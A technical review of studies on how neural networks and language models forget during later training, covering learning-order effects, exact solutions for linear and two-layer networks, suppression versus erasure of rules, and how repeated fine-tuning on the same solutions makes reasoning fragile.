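In *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024) compared the order in which Llama 2, an open language model with seven billion weights, learned examples with the order in which it forgot them. They used 21 sets of questions, covering science, reading comprehension, grammar and other subjects, and reduced the choices for each question to the right answer and one wrong one. For each set, they first trained the model on up to 1,000 questions paired with their correct answers. They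 then trained it on the same questions with randomly chosen answers, and finally with the correct answers again.

They counted a question as forgotten at the first epoch of random-answer training in which the model's confidence in the correct answer was 0.6 or lower, and as learned at the first epoch of the final stage in which it was at least 0.6. Guessing between two answers would give a confidence of 0.5. They left out questions the model never learned or never forgot, which avoids the problem with the image study's definition. Preliminary runs with other thresholds gave similar results.

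The earlier the model learned a question, the later it tended to forget it. The correlation was consistent across the sets but modest. Zhang and colleagues suggest it was not stronger because fine-tuning mostly adapts a pretrained model to tasks it can already partly do, so the order of learning may reflect what the model could already do more than how difficult each question is.

The order of the training stages may also explain some of the correlation. The final stage begins where the random-answer training stopped. Suppose the model's confidence ends that training at 0.55 on one question and 0.20 on another. Confidence on the first question probably fell below 0.6 later than on the second, and it needs a smaller increase to reach 0.6 again. The first question will therefore look slower to forget and quicker to learn, even if the two are equally difficult. Measuring learning during the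 original fine-tuning would remove this overlap, although many questions would then start above the threshold because the model already knew the answers.

For individual questions, Zhang and colleagues found that the model's confidence before the random-answer training did not predict forgetting. This gives no support to the simpler explanation that the model forgot a question late because it was very sure of the answer to begin with. Confidence did help predict forgetting across whole sets of questions, with the model forgetting more from sets where it was less confident. Difficulty did not reliably predict forgetting. Something other than initial confidence must determine which questions within a set the model forgets first, but the researchers did not identify it.

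Random answers are also an unusual kind of later training, because about half of them contradict what the model has just learned about the questions being tested. That makes them more like the mislabeled photographs than like legal or medical text. But the researchers did train on random answers to one set of questions and test on another. The amount of forgetting depended mainly on the old material being tested rather than on the new material, as it did with the choice of images to replay. Performance on commonsense questions held up fairly well whichever set supplied the random answers, while performance on questions about whether one sentence follows from another did not.

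### When a model half knows the answer

A language model has already learned a great deal before fine-tuning, unlike an image classifier that starts from random weights. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) measured how much this prior knowledge speeds up learning. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the codes for 800 terms in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalog of medical signs and symptoms. The code for ataxia, for instance, is HP:0001251.

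Before training, the model's single most likely answer was the right code for only 22 of the terms. The researchers then sampled 50 answers per term, allowing less likely ones to appear, and said that the model had latent knowledge of a term if at least one answer was correct. Training ran for 20 epochs, with each fact phrased in five ways.

The model took an average of 2.9 epochs to learn facts it had latent knowledge of and 11.4 to learn the others. By the end, it had learned 98.4% of the first group and 69.7% of the second. Learning was also faster when the model had more prior knowledge, averaging one epoch when at least a tenth of its sampled answers were correct and 3.4 when fewer were. After adjusting for how common the terms are in medical writing, the model was still about 2.6 times as likely to learn a not-yet-learned fact in a given epoch if it had latent knowledge of it.

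The number of fine-tuning steps can therefore be a misleading measure of how quickly a model learned something. A model that needed three epochs to learn a fact may have mostly learned it during pretraining, with fine-tuning only raising the right code from an occasional answer to the most likely one. The fact might last because of that long preparation, or it might be easily forgotten if fine-tuning made only a small change that another small change can reverse.

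Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi offer a little evidence on durability from a similar catalog called the Gene Ontology. Before fine-tuning, the model knew 43 of the codes they tested well enough to give them as its first answer. They included 22 of these in the fine-tuning data and left out the other 21, which the model was more likely to forget. Prior knowledge alone therefore did not prevent forgetting. Continued practice helped, although 43 codes are too few to say by how much.

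### Practice, margin and rehearsal

Practice may explain some of the pattern in images as well. A network that gets an image right from epoch 10 has another 90 epochs to practice it before the task changes, compared with 20 for an image it gets right from epoch 80. Loftus found in the old data he reanalyzed that extra practice after mastering a list slows forgetting in people. But direct practice cannot be the whole explanation, because the correlation of 0.995 was for test images, on which the networks never trained. Those images could still benefit indirectly from practice on similar training images.

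Quickly learned images probably also have a larger margin when the task changes. The margin is the logit of the correct label minus the highest logit among the other labels, and the network gets the image right as long as the margin is above zero. For example, if a quickly learned image has a margin of 10 and loses 3 points in each epoch of later training, while a slowly learned one has a margin of 1 and loses 2, the network gets the slowly learned image wrong after one epoch but still gets the quickly learned one right after three. This is how quickly learned images can be forgotten last despite the finding that the largest gains in logits go with the largest losses.

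It also means that the image experiments have not separated quick learning from strong learning, since they count a barely correct image the same as a securely correct one. As with the invented concepts, a fair test would compare quickly and slowly learned images that had similar margins when the later training began.

Training on new data may also rehearse what the model learned from the old data. If the old classes include foxes and the new ones include wolves, training on wolves can help to maintain the features for fur and ears that the model uses to recognize a typical fox, but it won't help with a fox photographed through a dirty window. *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect support for this idea. The researchers gave more weight during fine-tuning to new examples that the pretrained model already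 found easy. When they fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, on mathematics problems this way, it kept 5.4% more of its accuracy on earlier kinds of data than with ordinary fine-tuning, while its accuracy on a separate mathematics test was only 0.8% lower. Easy examples might help by rehearsing what the model knows, but they also have a low loss, so they may simply change the model's weights less.

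Rehearsal is probably not the main reason for the pattern in images. The best choice of old images to replay stayed much the same when the new photographs had random labels, which do little to make a network preserve its old categories. This evidence is indirect because those networks replayed some of the old images throughout.

### The order stays while the amount changes

All of these studies compare items within one model, not different ways of teaching a behavior. The image experiments suggest that the total amount of forgetting can change while the order stays the same. Larger networks and larger replay buffers reduced total forgetting, but the slowly learned images were still forgotten first. The setup determined how far forgetting extended to images that were learned faster.

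Suppose a developer trains two copies of a model to refuse dangerous requests. One copy, trained with a low learning rate, learns to refuse blatant requests by step 20 and borderline ones by step 200. The other, trained with a high learning rate, learns them by steps 2 and 20. In both copies, the blatant cases may well outlast the borderline ones. But the second copy's refusals of borderline requests are not as secure as the first copy's refusals of blatant ones, even though both took 20 steps to learn. The higher learning rate did not make borderline requests easier to judge or add other examples that support the right response.

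The ranking could still help the developer decide what to test. If refusals are forgotten in the same order as images, refusals of borderline requests will start to fail first, and the model could still score perfectly on a test of only blatant requests well after that.

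## When the cause of fast learning also causes fast overwriting

Image classifiers tend to keep what they learned first, while language models trained on invented concepts forgot the most where they had improved the most. One mechanism can produce both patterns. In networks simple enough to solve exactly, whatever makes an association quick to learn can also make it quick to overwrite, depending on the later training data.

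### One weight at a time

Linear regression predicts a number by multiplying each input feature by a weight and adding up the results. Assume that the features average zero and are uncorrelated, so that each weight learns independently of the others. Let $L$ be a feature's variance in the first training data, which measures how widely its values spread, and let $T$ be the correct value of its weight. A wrong weight adds $\tfrac{1}{2}L(w-T)^2$ to the average loss, so the gradient is $L(w-T)$. If the steps are tiny, training becomes a continuous process called gradient flow:

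$$\frac{dw}{dt} = L(T-w), \qquad w(t) = T\left(1-e^{-Lt}\right)$$

The solution on the right assumes that the weight starts at zero. A large variance produces large gradients, so the weight moves quickly. It reaches 90% of its correct value at time 2.3 when $L=1$ and at time 23 when $L=0.1$.

Now suppose the model trains on other data, in which the feature has variance $M$ and the correct weight is zero. After a further time $s$, the weight keeps a fraction $e^{-Ms}$ of its value. If the variances are the same as before, then at $s=2.3$ the quickly learned weight keeps 10% of its value and the slowly learned one keeps 79%. Both had reached 90% of their correct values when later training began, so a difference in starting level cannot explain the quickly learned weight's faster decay.

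The gap also appears when both weights train for the same time. At time 2.3, the quick weight has reached 0.90 of its correct value and the slow one only 0.21. After an equal period of later training, the quick weight has fallen to 0.09 and the slow one to 0.16. The quick weight started higher and ended lower, and only that outcome would count as real fragility in the study of invented concepts.

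Real training moves in separate steps. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025), which concerns networks that gradually lose the ability to learn new tasks, gives the corresponding formula. With a learning rate of $\eta$, a share $(1-\eta\lambda)^K$ remains after $K$ steps, where $\lambda$ corresponds to the variance. With $\eta=0.1$, for example, 23 steps leave 9% when $\lambda$ is 1 and 79% when it is 0.1. The same formula describes how the error shrinks during learning and how the old value of the weight shrinks during forgetting, so a direction that is learned quickly can also be forgotten quickly.

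But $L$ and $M$ describe different datasets, and nothing forces them to match.

| Variance at first ($L$) | Variance later ($M$) | Correct weight later | Time to learn 90% | Share retained at $s=2.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Zero | 2.3 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Zero | 23 | 79% |
| 1 | 0.01 | Zero | 2.3 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 1 | Zero | 23 | 10% |
| 1 | 1 | Unchanged | 2.3 | 110% |

When the feature hardly varies in the later data, the model keeps almost everything it learned about that feature, however fast it learned it. A slowly learned weight can be overwritten quickly if its feature becomes prominent later. When the correct weight stays the same, later training moves the learned weight closer to it. Learning speed predicts forgetting only to the extent that the same features are prominent in both datasets and require different outputs. This may be common in language, since frequent words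 and basic grammar are prominent in almost any text.

Ding, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Forgetting in Continual Learning with Linear Regression*, found a matching result for whole tasks. Given enough data, forgetting tends to be worse when the tasks with larger variances come later in the sequence. They saw the same pattern in simulations with deep networks.

A different kind of forgetting favors the quick learner. Gao, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Learning Under Forgetting*, analyzed a linear model that keeps training on its original data while every weight also shrinks by a fixed proportion $d$ at each step, as happens with the common training setting called weight decay. Each weight settles at a fixed share of its correct value:

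$$\text{share} = \frac{(1-d)\,\eta\lambda}{d+(1-d)\,\eta\lambda}$$

With $\eta=0.1$ and $d=0.01$, a weight with variance 1 settles at 91% and one with variance 0.1 at 50%. Both decay equally strongly, but training restores the higher-variance weight faster. The same property that makes an association quick to learn therefore protects it, provided the old data keep coming and the source of forgetting affects all weights equally.

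Schmid and Murray (2024), in *Dynamics of Supervised and Reinforcement Learning in the Non-Linear Perceptron*, studied a slightly more realistic network, which has a single layer of weights and sorts inputs into two classes. With supervised learning, noisier inputs made the network learn a task faster and also forget it faster when it went on to other tasks, even though training on the original task always stopped at the same level of alignment with the ideal weights. They suggest a trade-off between learning speed and forgetting. With reinforcement learning, however, noise could speed learning up or slow it down, while forgetting still became faster.

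### Two weights in a row

In linear regression, a weight's speed depends on how much its feature varies. Adding a second layer makes the strength of the association matter too. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the learning equations for networks with two layers of weights and purely linear calculations. Consider one path through such a network, with weight $p$ in the first layer and $q$ in the second. The output is the input multiplied by $pq$, so the strength of the association is $a=pq$. If the input has variance 1 and the correct strength is $T$, gradient flow gives

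$$\frac{dp}{dt} = q(T-a), \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = p(T-a)$$

Each weight's rate of change is multiplied by the other weight. If the two start equal, they stay equal, so $p^2=q^2=a$. The product rule then gives

$$\frac{da}{dt} = (p^2+q^2)(T-a) = 2a(T-a)$$

The strength follows an S-shaped curve. It grows slowly while $a$ is small, speeds up, and levels off near the target. If two associations have targets of 10 and 1 and both start at 0.01, the strong one reaches 90% of its target at time 0.46 and the weak one at time 3.4. In a single-layer network, both would take about 2.3.

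In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli apply these equations to a network that learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The difference between animals and plants accounts for more of the data than the difference between birds and fish, so the network learns it sooner.

Now let later training set the correct strength to zero, with everything else unchanged. The equation becomes $da/dt=-2a^2$, and its solution is

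$$a(t) = \frac{a_0}{1+2a_0t}$$

where $a_0$ is the strength when later training begins. The next table follows the two associations from their full strengths of 10 and 1.

| | Strong association | Weak association |
|---|---|---|
| Time to learn 90% | 0.46 | 3.4 |
| Strength after later training for time 1 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Points lost | 9.52 | 0.67 |
| Share lost | 95% | 67% |
| Time until strength falls to 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
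| Time to fall from 1 to 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The strong association, which the network learned first, loses more points than the weak one and a larger share of its starting value, but it stays above 0.5 for almost twice as long. At time 0.45, it has fallen to 1, where the weak association started. From then on it declines just as the weak one did, 0.45 time units later, so the two are equally durable by Loftus's measure.

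The same network can therefore show "larger gain, larger loss" when forgetting is measured in points lost and "first learned, last forgotten" when it is measured by time above a threshold. This small model doesn't prove that Yao and colleagues found the opposite pattern from Hacohen and Tuytelaars because of the same difference in measures.

The threshold result assumes that both associations need the same strength to work. If each instead needs half of its own original strength, the order reverses, and the strong one fails at time 0.05 and the weak one at time 0.5. This could happen when a strongly trained response, such as a refusal, has only a small margin over its alternative.

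The exact solution for learning assumes uncorrelated inputs with equal variance, a small learning rate, two layers with balanced weights, and associations that don't compete for the same units in the middle of the network. Saxe and colleagues also simulated networks that started from small random weights, which met some of these conditions only roughly, and the formula still described their learning curves well. It even worked for a nonlinear network on the same task, although they warn that this probably depends on the problem. The calculation of forgetting also assumes that later training uses both associations equally and drives both to zero. If the later data used only one of them, the other would not change.

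### Overlap between old and new

Both worked examples are cases of a more general rule. Suppose a network takes one training step on a new example $x'$, where its output $f(x')$ falls short of the correct value by an error $e$. For a squared loss, the step changes the weights by $\eta\, e\, \nabla f(x')$, where $\nabla f$ lists how much the output would change with each weight. The output for an old example $x$ then changes by approximately

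$$\Delta f(x) \approx \eta \; e \; \big[\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x')\big]$$

The term in brackets is the overlap between the two gradients, also called the kernel. It is large when both outputs depend strongly on the same weights. If the old example's gradient is (3, 4) and the new one's is (4, 3), the overlap is 24. With an error of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.01, the old output moves by 0.12. If the new gradient is (4, −3) instead, the overlap is zero and the old output does not change.

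In linear regression, the overlap between two values of a feature is their product, which is why the rates depend on the variance. In the two-layer network, the overlap also contains the factor $p^2+q^2$, or $2a$. A strong association therefore has large gradients, so training can strengthen it quickly, and training on something else can weaken it through the same gradients.

Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, extended this reasoning from single steps to whole tasks. They assumed that the gradients of the outputs stay fixed during training, which is approximately true of very wide networks. In their formula, forgetting depends on three factors:

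- how strongly the old task's outputs respond to changes along its main directions in the space of weights
- how closely the new task's directions line up with those directions
- how much error the model has left to correct on the new task

If the model already predicts the new data perfectly, it neither learns nor forgets anything, however similar the tasks are. Two later tasks can also push old outputs in opposite directions, so that their effects cancel out. The formula counts any change in an old prediction as forgetting, even an improvement, so a large overlap means that old predictions could change, but not necessarily for the worse.

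Measurements of overlap also go out of date. *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026) tested an early-warning signal that summarizes the old task as it stood when training on it ended. When forgetting was fast, the weights moved so far within a few steps that the summary no longer described the old task at their new position. On features from CIFAR-10 images, the signal's correlation with actual forgetting was only 0.46. Retesting the network on old data gave correlations of 0.78 to 0.84 across the fast settings. A single measurement taken beforehand is therefore least reliable when forgetting is fast, which is when a developer would most like to predict it.

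### Where new tasks land in trained networks

In *A Spectral Perspective on Catastrophic Forgetting*, Kallel, Jamoussi and colleagues (2026) examined whether real networks reuse the same directions for old and new learning. They studied three networks that each learned four tasks in sequence. One imitated the movements of a robot arm, one classified photographs, and one, GPT-2, learned English, mathematical text, computer code and German. The researchers broke each layer's weights down into modes, each of which links one pattern of inputs to one pattern of outputs with a certain strength. In a random layer, nearly all these strengths lie within a range that theory predicts. Training pushes some strengths outside that range, and the modes with those strengths form what the paper calls the spectral edge.

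In one sample layer from each network, the second task's inputs aligned with the strong end of this edge 6.3 to 7.3 times more than with ordinary modes, even before training on that task began. The weight changes during training were concentrated there too. When the researchers undid the changes involving the edge, performance on the newly learned task got worse, and performance on earlier tasks improved in 16 of 18 comparisons. In the linear model's terms, directions with a large $L$ also tended to have a large $M$.

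They then trained the networks again while blocking all changes that involved the edge. In the photograph classifier, this cut forgetting from 54% to 28% of what the network had originally gained. Protecting the same number of ordinary modes left it at 51%. The new tasks ended with almost the same loss as before, so learning them hadn't required the old directions, which were just where the gradients were largest. Forgetting fell by about a third in the robot-arm network but by only a tenth in GPT-2, so most of GPT-2's forgetting came through changes that this protection did not block.

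This is good evidence that learning and overwriting share a route, but the researchers didn't time how fast each network learned particular behaviors.

### A grammar with quick and slow rules

Luo and colleagues compared the order in which models learn behaviors with the order in which they lose them. They trained small language models on an invented language called the Random Hierarchy Model, in which every sequence starts as a single symbol. A rule expands that symbol into a pair of symbols, further rules expand each of those into a pair, and after four rounds there are 16 symbols, which are the tokens the language models are trained on. Level-1 rules produce neighboring pairs of tokens, while the level-4 rule determines how the two halves of the sequence fit together.

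Each symbol can expand into any of $m$ pairs, which work like synonyms. No two symbols share a pair, so parsing a finished sequence reveals exactly which rules produced it. The main experiments used 24 symbols and values of $m$ from 6 to 10.

After the models were pretrained on the full language, the researchers fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of each symbol's expansion rules. The other half, the deleted rules, never appeared in these data, which contained no new rules and no instruction to avoid the deleted ones. The researchers then had the models write sequences and counted how often they used a deleted rule.

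During pretraining, the models learned low-level rules first. During fine-tuning, they also stopped using the low-level rules first. For levels 2 to 4, the time needed to learn a level $\ell$ grows roughly as

$$t_{\text{learn}} \propto m^{\ell+1}$$

The bottom level is quicker than this formula implies, with a time proportional to $m$. The time needed to suppress the deleted rules grows much more slowly with the level:

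$$t_{\text{suppress}} \propto m_{\text{keep}}^{\,\ell/2}$$

Here $m_{\text{keep}}$ is the number of expansions each symbol keeps. The next table applies both formulas to a language in which each symbol keeps three of its six expansions, with each formula's time for level 2 set to 1.

| Level | Relative time to learn | Relative time to suppress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 1.7 |
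| 4 | 36 | 3 |

Rules that were learned faster were also suppressed sooner, but the differences in how long they lasted were much smaller than the differences in learning time. Rules that took 36 times as long to learn lasted only three times as long.

A large initial gain cannot explain the order, because half of the expansions at every level used deleted rules when fine-tuning began. But the comparison is between different rules in one model, and low-level rules differ from high-level ones in more than learning speed.

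### Why the quick rules go first

Luo and colleagues propose that suppression time depends on how much fine-tuning changes the correct predictions. At level 1, a given token has about six possible partners, each with probability 1/6. After the deletions, three of them have probability 1/3 and the other three have probability 0, so each probability has changed by 1/6. At higher levels, many chains of rules lead from the context to the next token. Averaging over these chains shrinks the typical change in proportion to $1/m_{\text{keep}}^{\ell/2}$. If suppression time is inversely proportional to this change, the formula for suppression follows.

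That simple form assumes that fine-tuning keeps only a small fraction of the rules, and three of six is not quite a small fraction. The paper's fuller expression predicts the same order, but makes the change at level 1 about 3.8 times the change at level 4, instead of 5.2 times.

The strength of the link between a token and the symbols above it matters in both pretraining and fine-tuning. But in pretraining, the model has to pick these links out of random variation in the data and build internal features for each level, while fine-tuning can use features that already exist. The researchers think this difference is the main reason that suppression takes much less time than learning, and that this time varies much less between levels.

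This result is the opposite of the pattern in photographs. In the grammar, the same contexts recur in later training with different correct answers, and the low-level rules change the most. Photographs of new classes, by contrast, contain little information about the old ones.

### A much slower loss inside the model

The models stopped producing deleted rules long before they lost the ability to interpret them. To test this, the researchers replaced part of a sequence with a deleted synonym, leaving its meaning in the grammar unchanged, and compared the model's internal states for the two versions. A model trained on the full language treats such synonyms almost identically. The internal states began to diverge only after orders of magnitude more fine-tuning than it took for the deleted rules to disappear from the model's output.

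When a deleted rule appeared earlier in a sequence, the model could at first still use it to predict a permitted continuation. This ability declined at about the time the internal states diverged.

Suppression had moved up the levels in order, but the internal features for the three levels tested began to deteriorate at similar times. In this experiment, "first learned, first lost" held for the model's output but not for these features.

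The researchers suspected that the two kinds of loss had different causes, and they tested this by changing the learning rate. Their optimizer, Adam, makes each weight update roughly the size of the learning rate $\eta$. If the updates keep pointing the same way, a weight moves a distance of about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps. If they point in random directions, many of them cancel out, and it moves only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The number of steps needed to cover a given distance is therefore

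$$t \propto \frac{1}{\eta} \ \text{for steady updates}, \qquad t \propto \frac{1}{\eta^2} \ \text{for random ones}$$

They compared learning rates of 0.00003, 0.0001 and 0.0003. Tripling the learning rate cut the time to suppression to about a third, which matches the formula for steady updates. It also cut the time to the loss of internal features to about a ninth, which matches the formula for random updates. A trainer who stops as soon as a behavior disappears from the outputs will therefore do less damage to the underlying features with a lower learning rate, even though training takes more steps.

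A further experiment changed the loss so that training no longer pushed down tokens that were already very unlikely. The use of deleted rules then leveled off at a low rate, but the internal features deteriorated on the same schedule as before, so continued pressure against the rules evidently did not destroy the features. Pulling the weights back toward their pretrained values delayed or prevented the deterioration, while strong weight decay made it happen sooner. Neither changed the initial suppression of the rules.

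Retraining on the full language also distinguished suppression from erasure. In the single run reported, a model that had stopped using the deleted rules but still had the internal features relearned levels 2 to 4 faster than a new model learned them from scratch. Once the features were gone, only level 4 was still relearned faster. In a rare case of quick learning without quick relearning, level 1 always took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch, because a new model learns it within very few steps, whereas the fine-tuned model first had to undo its suppression.

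### From the grammar to English and French

For a more natural test, Luo and colleagues trained a model with about 34 million weights on documents that switched at random between English and French sentences, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before step 100. To test whether it could still process French, they compared its internal states for coherent French sentences and the same sentences with most of the words shuffled. The states became much more alike only after about step 100, which suggests that the model was losing the structure of the language.

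When the researchers resumed bilingual training from the model saved at step 100, the model recovered its French almost immediately. When they resumed from step 1,000 or later, recovery took much longer, almost as long as for a model that had seen only English. The results were similar when they fine-tuned on French and removed English, and when they replaced French with Turkish.

The interval between suppression and erasure was far shorter here than in the invented grammar, so a developer cannot assume that a behavior missing from the outputs will stay intact inside the model for long. The experiment supports the existence of two timescales, but because it removed one whole language at a time, it doesn't test whether the parts of French that the model learned first were lost first. In larger code-writing models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, fine-tuning on a single formatting style gave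 a similar separation only in some cases.

The explanation of the suppression times is also incomplete. The argument from the first training step is sound only for level 1, where the model can adjust its predictions without changing its features. When the researchers held the network's gradients fixed, as in the analysis by Doan and colleagues, the simplified model matched the real one at level 1 but was too slow at the higher levels. The formula still fits all four levels, and nobody has yet explained why. The experiments also used only supervised fine-tuning, and the main experiments just narrowed the data, whereas a model adapted to law or medicine has new material to learn.

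One smaller experiment did introduce new material, replacing all the rules at one level with freshly drawn ones and leaving the other levels alone. The model quickly lost its ability to predict from structure at the changed level and above, then slowly rebuilt it. Recovery took longer when the changed level was lower, because every level above depended on it. The lowest-level rules, which the model had originally learned fastest, therefore took the longest to replace.

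## Repetition, variety and early exposure in the first training

Most of the experiments so far compared different things that one model had learned. Two studies from 2026 instead compared copies of a model that learned the same thing in different ways and then received the same later training. One study varied how often the same text appeared in the first training, and the other varied how early the material was introduced.

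### What repetition buys at first

Good worked solutions to hard problems are expensive, so developers often train on a small set many times. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* that this repetition can work better than using more data. They fine-tuned three language models on long step-by-step solutions for 51,200 updates per run, so runs with fewer solutions repeated them more often. The table shows the results for one model, Olmo3-7B, averaged over two mathematics competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions.

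| Different solutions | Times the model saw each | Test accuracy | Training tokens it predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200 | 1 | 17.2% | 75.7% |
| 12,800 | 4 | 27.6% | 84.1% |
| 3,200 | 16 | 38.5% | 98.0% |
| 400 | 128 | 38.4% | 100% |

Accuracy stopped rising once the model had nearly memorized its training solutions. The smallest of the three models, Qwen3-4B, peaked at 29.1% after eight passes and fell to 12.4% after 128.

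Much of the improvement came from the model finishing its answers. Olmo3-7B finished only 24% of its attempts after one pass, but close to 89% after 32 passes, and unfinished answers scored zero. Training on solutions with wrong final answers also worked about as well as training on correct ones. Repetition may therefore have taught the model to complete long reasoning more than it taught any mathematics. Kopiczko and colleagues report that repetition caused no additional catastrophic forgetting, but this refers to what the models lost during this training. They did not test whether the new reasoning would survive another stage of training.

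### Three copies with the same score

Sheikh tested this with the copies of Qwen3.5-9B-Base described earlier. The drilled model trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and the once-trained model trained on 4,480 solutions once each. These two differ in the number of problems as well as in repetition, so Sheikh added a fresh-solution model, which trained on the drilled model's 579 problems just as often but with a different correct solution almost every time.

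All three copies trained for the same 140 updates, so the comparison tests repetition and has no bearing on speed.

The test consisted of 221 competition problems that none of the copies had trained on. Sheikh began every answer with the marker that opens the model's reasoning, so a copy would not lose points merely because it no longer started reasoning on its own. Each copy then continued training on material that taught no mathematics. The most realistic version used one epoch of 8,544 everyday instructions. Two stress tests ran for only 20 updates, at triple the learning rate. The instruction test used the same kind of instructions, and the answer-only test used puzzles whose training answers contained no reasoning.

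| Accuracy | Base model | Drilled | Once-trained | Fresh-solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before later training | 94.7% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| After one epoch of instructions | 94.5% | 86.0% | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| After the instruction stress test | 95.6% | 59.3% | 94.7% | 94.9% |
| After the answer-only stress test | 91.7% | 22.5% | 94.8% | 94.2% |

The copies started at the same level, so this comparison avoids the shared-score problem that complicates the study of invented concepts. The drilled model also finished below the base model, which had gone through the same later training without any reasoning training first, so the drilled model lost more in later training than it had gained from reasoning training.

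The fresh-solution model had the same few problems and lost nothing, so the small number of problems did not cause the damage. This leaves repetition of the same texts as the remaining explanation. The damage also grew with the number of passes. Versions of the drilled model saved after 1.1 and 3.3 passes lost no more than about three points in either stress test. A version that stopped after five passes, the number that s1 uses, lost 9.5 points in the instruction test.

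In two more runs with new problems and new starting weights, the drilled model again lost more than the once-trained model, but the size of the gap varied widely. Across four sets of drilled solutions, the gap in the instruction stress test ranged from 12.6 to 61.1 points, and nothing Sheikh measured beforehand predicted which set would do worst. The pattern also appeared in a model with 35 billion weights, in NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, and on an arithmetic puzzle. When the training solutions came from a stronger model, as they do in s1 and LIMO, the gap in the instruction test was also large, at 59.6 points.

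### Overconfidence is not enough

Repetition raises the probability a model gives to the tokens it already ranks highest. Sheikh measured the probability each copy gave to the base model's own solutions. The drilled model gave the tokens in those solutions about 10% less probability than the base model did, while the other two copies had hardly changed. Most of the difference came from places where the drilled model kept the base model's top choice for the next token but gave it a higher probability, leaving less for the other tokens.

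To test whether this certainty caused the fragility, Sheikh trained another copy once on each of 4,480 solutions that the base model had written while sticking closely to its most likely choices. This copy's outputs moved about three-quarters as far from the base model's as the drilled model's had, but in both stress tests its loss stayed within two points of the once-trained model's. Overconfidence alone did not make the reasoning fragile. It did not protect the drilled model either, which counts against the idea that a network retains what it learned early simply because it is more confident about it.

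### Continuing the same adapter

In all of these tests, later training kept updating the same LoRA adapter that held the reasoning. Someone who downloads a released model often receives it with the adapter already merged into the original weights, and trains a new one. When Sheikh imitated this, the drilled model scored 96.2% after the epoch of instructions, with no loss. Sheikh had predicted it would lose at least five points more than the once-trained model. Training all of the merged weights for an epoch also did little harm.

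Even with merging, the drilled model scored 86.4% after the instruction stress test with a new adapter, compared with 95.1% for the once-trained model. This result comes from one run, but it suggests that drilling leaves a weakness in the weights and that continuing to train the same adapter makes it worse.

Sheikh's explanation for the second part resembles the two-layer network from the previous section, where each weight's rate of change depended on the size of the other. An adapter adds the product of two small matrices, $U$ and $V$, to each weight matrix it modifies. One update changes that product by approximately

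$$\Delta(UV) \approx U\,\Delta V + \Delta U\,V$$

The size of Adam's steps does not depend on the size of $U$ and $V$, so the same step changes their product more when the matrices are larger. Suppose $U$ and $V$ were single numbers, both equal to 1. Raising each by 0.1 would increase their product by 0.21. If $U$ were 2, the same two steps would increase it by 0.31. A new adapter starts with $U$ at zero in every copy, so its updates move all the copies about equally far.

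The measurements fit this explanation. The drilled model's $U$ matrices were twice as large overall as the once-trained model's. After five updates of the instruction stress test, its weights had moved 2.4 times as far as the once-trained model's, or 1.7 times excluding the output layer. With new adapters, the ratio never exceeded 1.05. Sheikh guesses that repetition enlarges $U$ because the same texts keep producing the same gradients, which add up, whereas the gradients of varied texts would partly cancel.

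The account cannot explain how much accuracy a model loses. At the ordinary learning rate, the drilled model's extra accuracy loss stayed between about 10 and 13 points from the 20th update to the end of the epoch, although its weights kept changing. Among the models drilled for about eight passes, the size of $U$ varied by a few percent, while the accuracy losses varied fivefold. The later updates were also almost at right angles to the changes that reasoning training had made. Unlike the toy weight, which moved back from 3 toward −1, the drilled model did not forget by reversing its earlier changes.

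### Repair, replay and failed predictions

The damage took little training to undo. After the instruction stress test, five updates on 160 new solutions raised the drilled model's score from 59.3% to 93.9%. After the answer-only test, they raised it from 22.5% to 92.8%. Twenty updates on examples of reasoning with almost no mathematics worked about as well, so the later training had suppressed the reasoning rather than erasing it.

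Replay could prevent much of the loss. Sheikh replaced two of the 32 examples in each batch with the drilled model's own training solutions. This cut the drilled model's extra loss from 13.1 points to 1.1 in a milder stage of 60 updates on instructions at the ordinary learning rate. In the stress tests, the drilled model scored 91.5% with replay and 59.3% without it, and 55.8% compared with 22.5%.

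Sheikh registered 87 predictions before seeing the results, and 24 failed. The most important failure concerned merged adapters, because it means the damage from ordinary later training mostly affects people who continue training an existing adapter. Sheikh also predicted that replay would at least halve the loss in both stress tests, but it narrowly missed that mark in the answer-only test.

Several predictions also failed when Sheikh tried the design on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to follow instructions. Training on the reasoning solutions lowered the model's accuracy instead of raising it. The epoch of instructions then reduced accuracy from 69.6% to 25.3% even in the version that had not been trained on the solutions, so the experiment could not isolate the effect of repetition.

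### A skill the model did not have

The main results all concern reasoning that the base model could already do. By contrast, it solved only 0.2% of the base-7 multiplication problems within the length limit. On this task, the drilled model learned far less in the first training than the once-trained model (37.9% against 66.3%), and the fresh-solution model was in between at 58.1%.

Training on fresh solutions did not protect this skill. After 60 updates on unrelated instructions, the fresh-solution model had fallen 19.4 points to 38.7%, the largest loss of the three models both in points and as a share of starting score. It still finished 12 points above the drilled model because it had learned much more in the first training. The once-trained model scored highest both before and after these updates. The instruction stress test then reduced all three models to below 0.5%.

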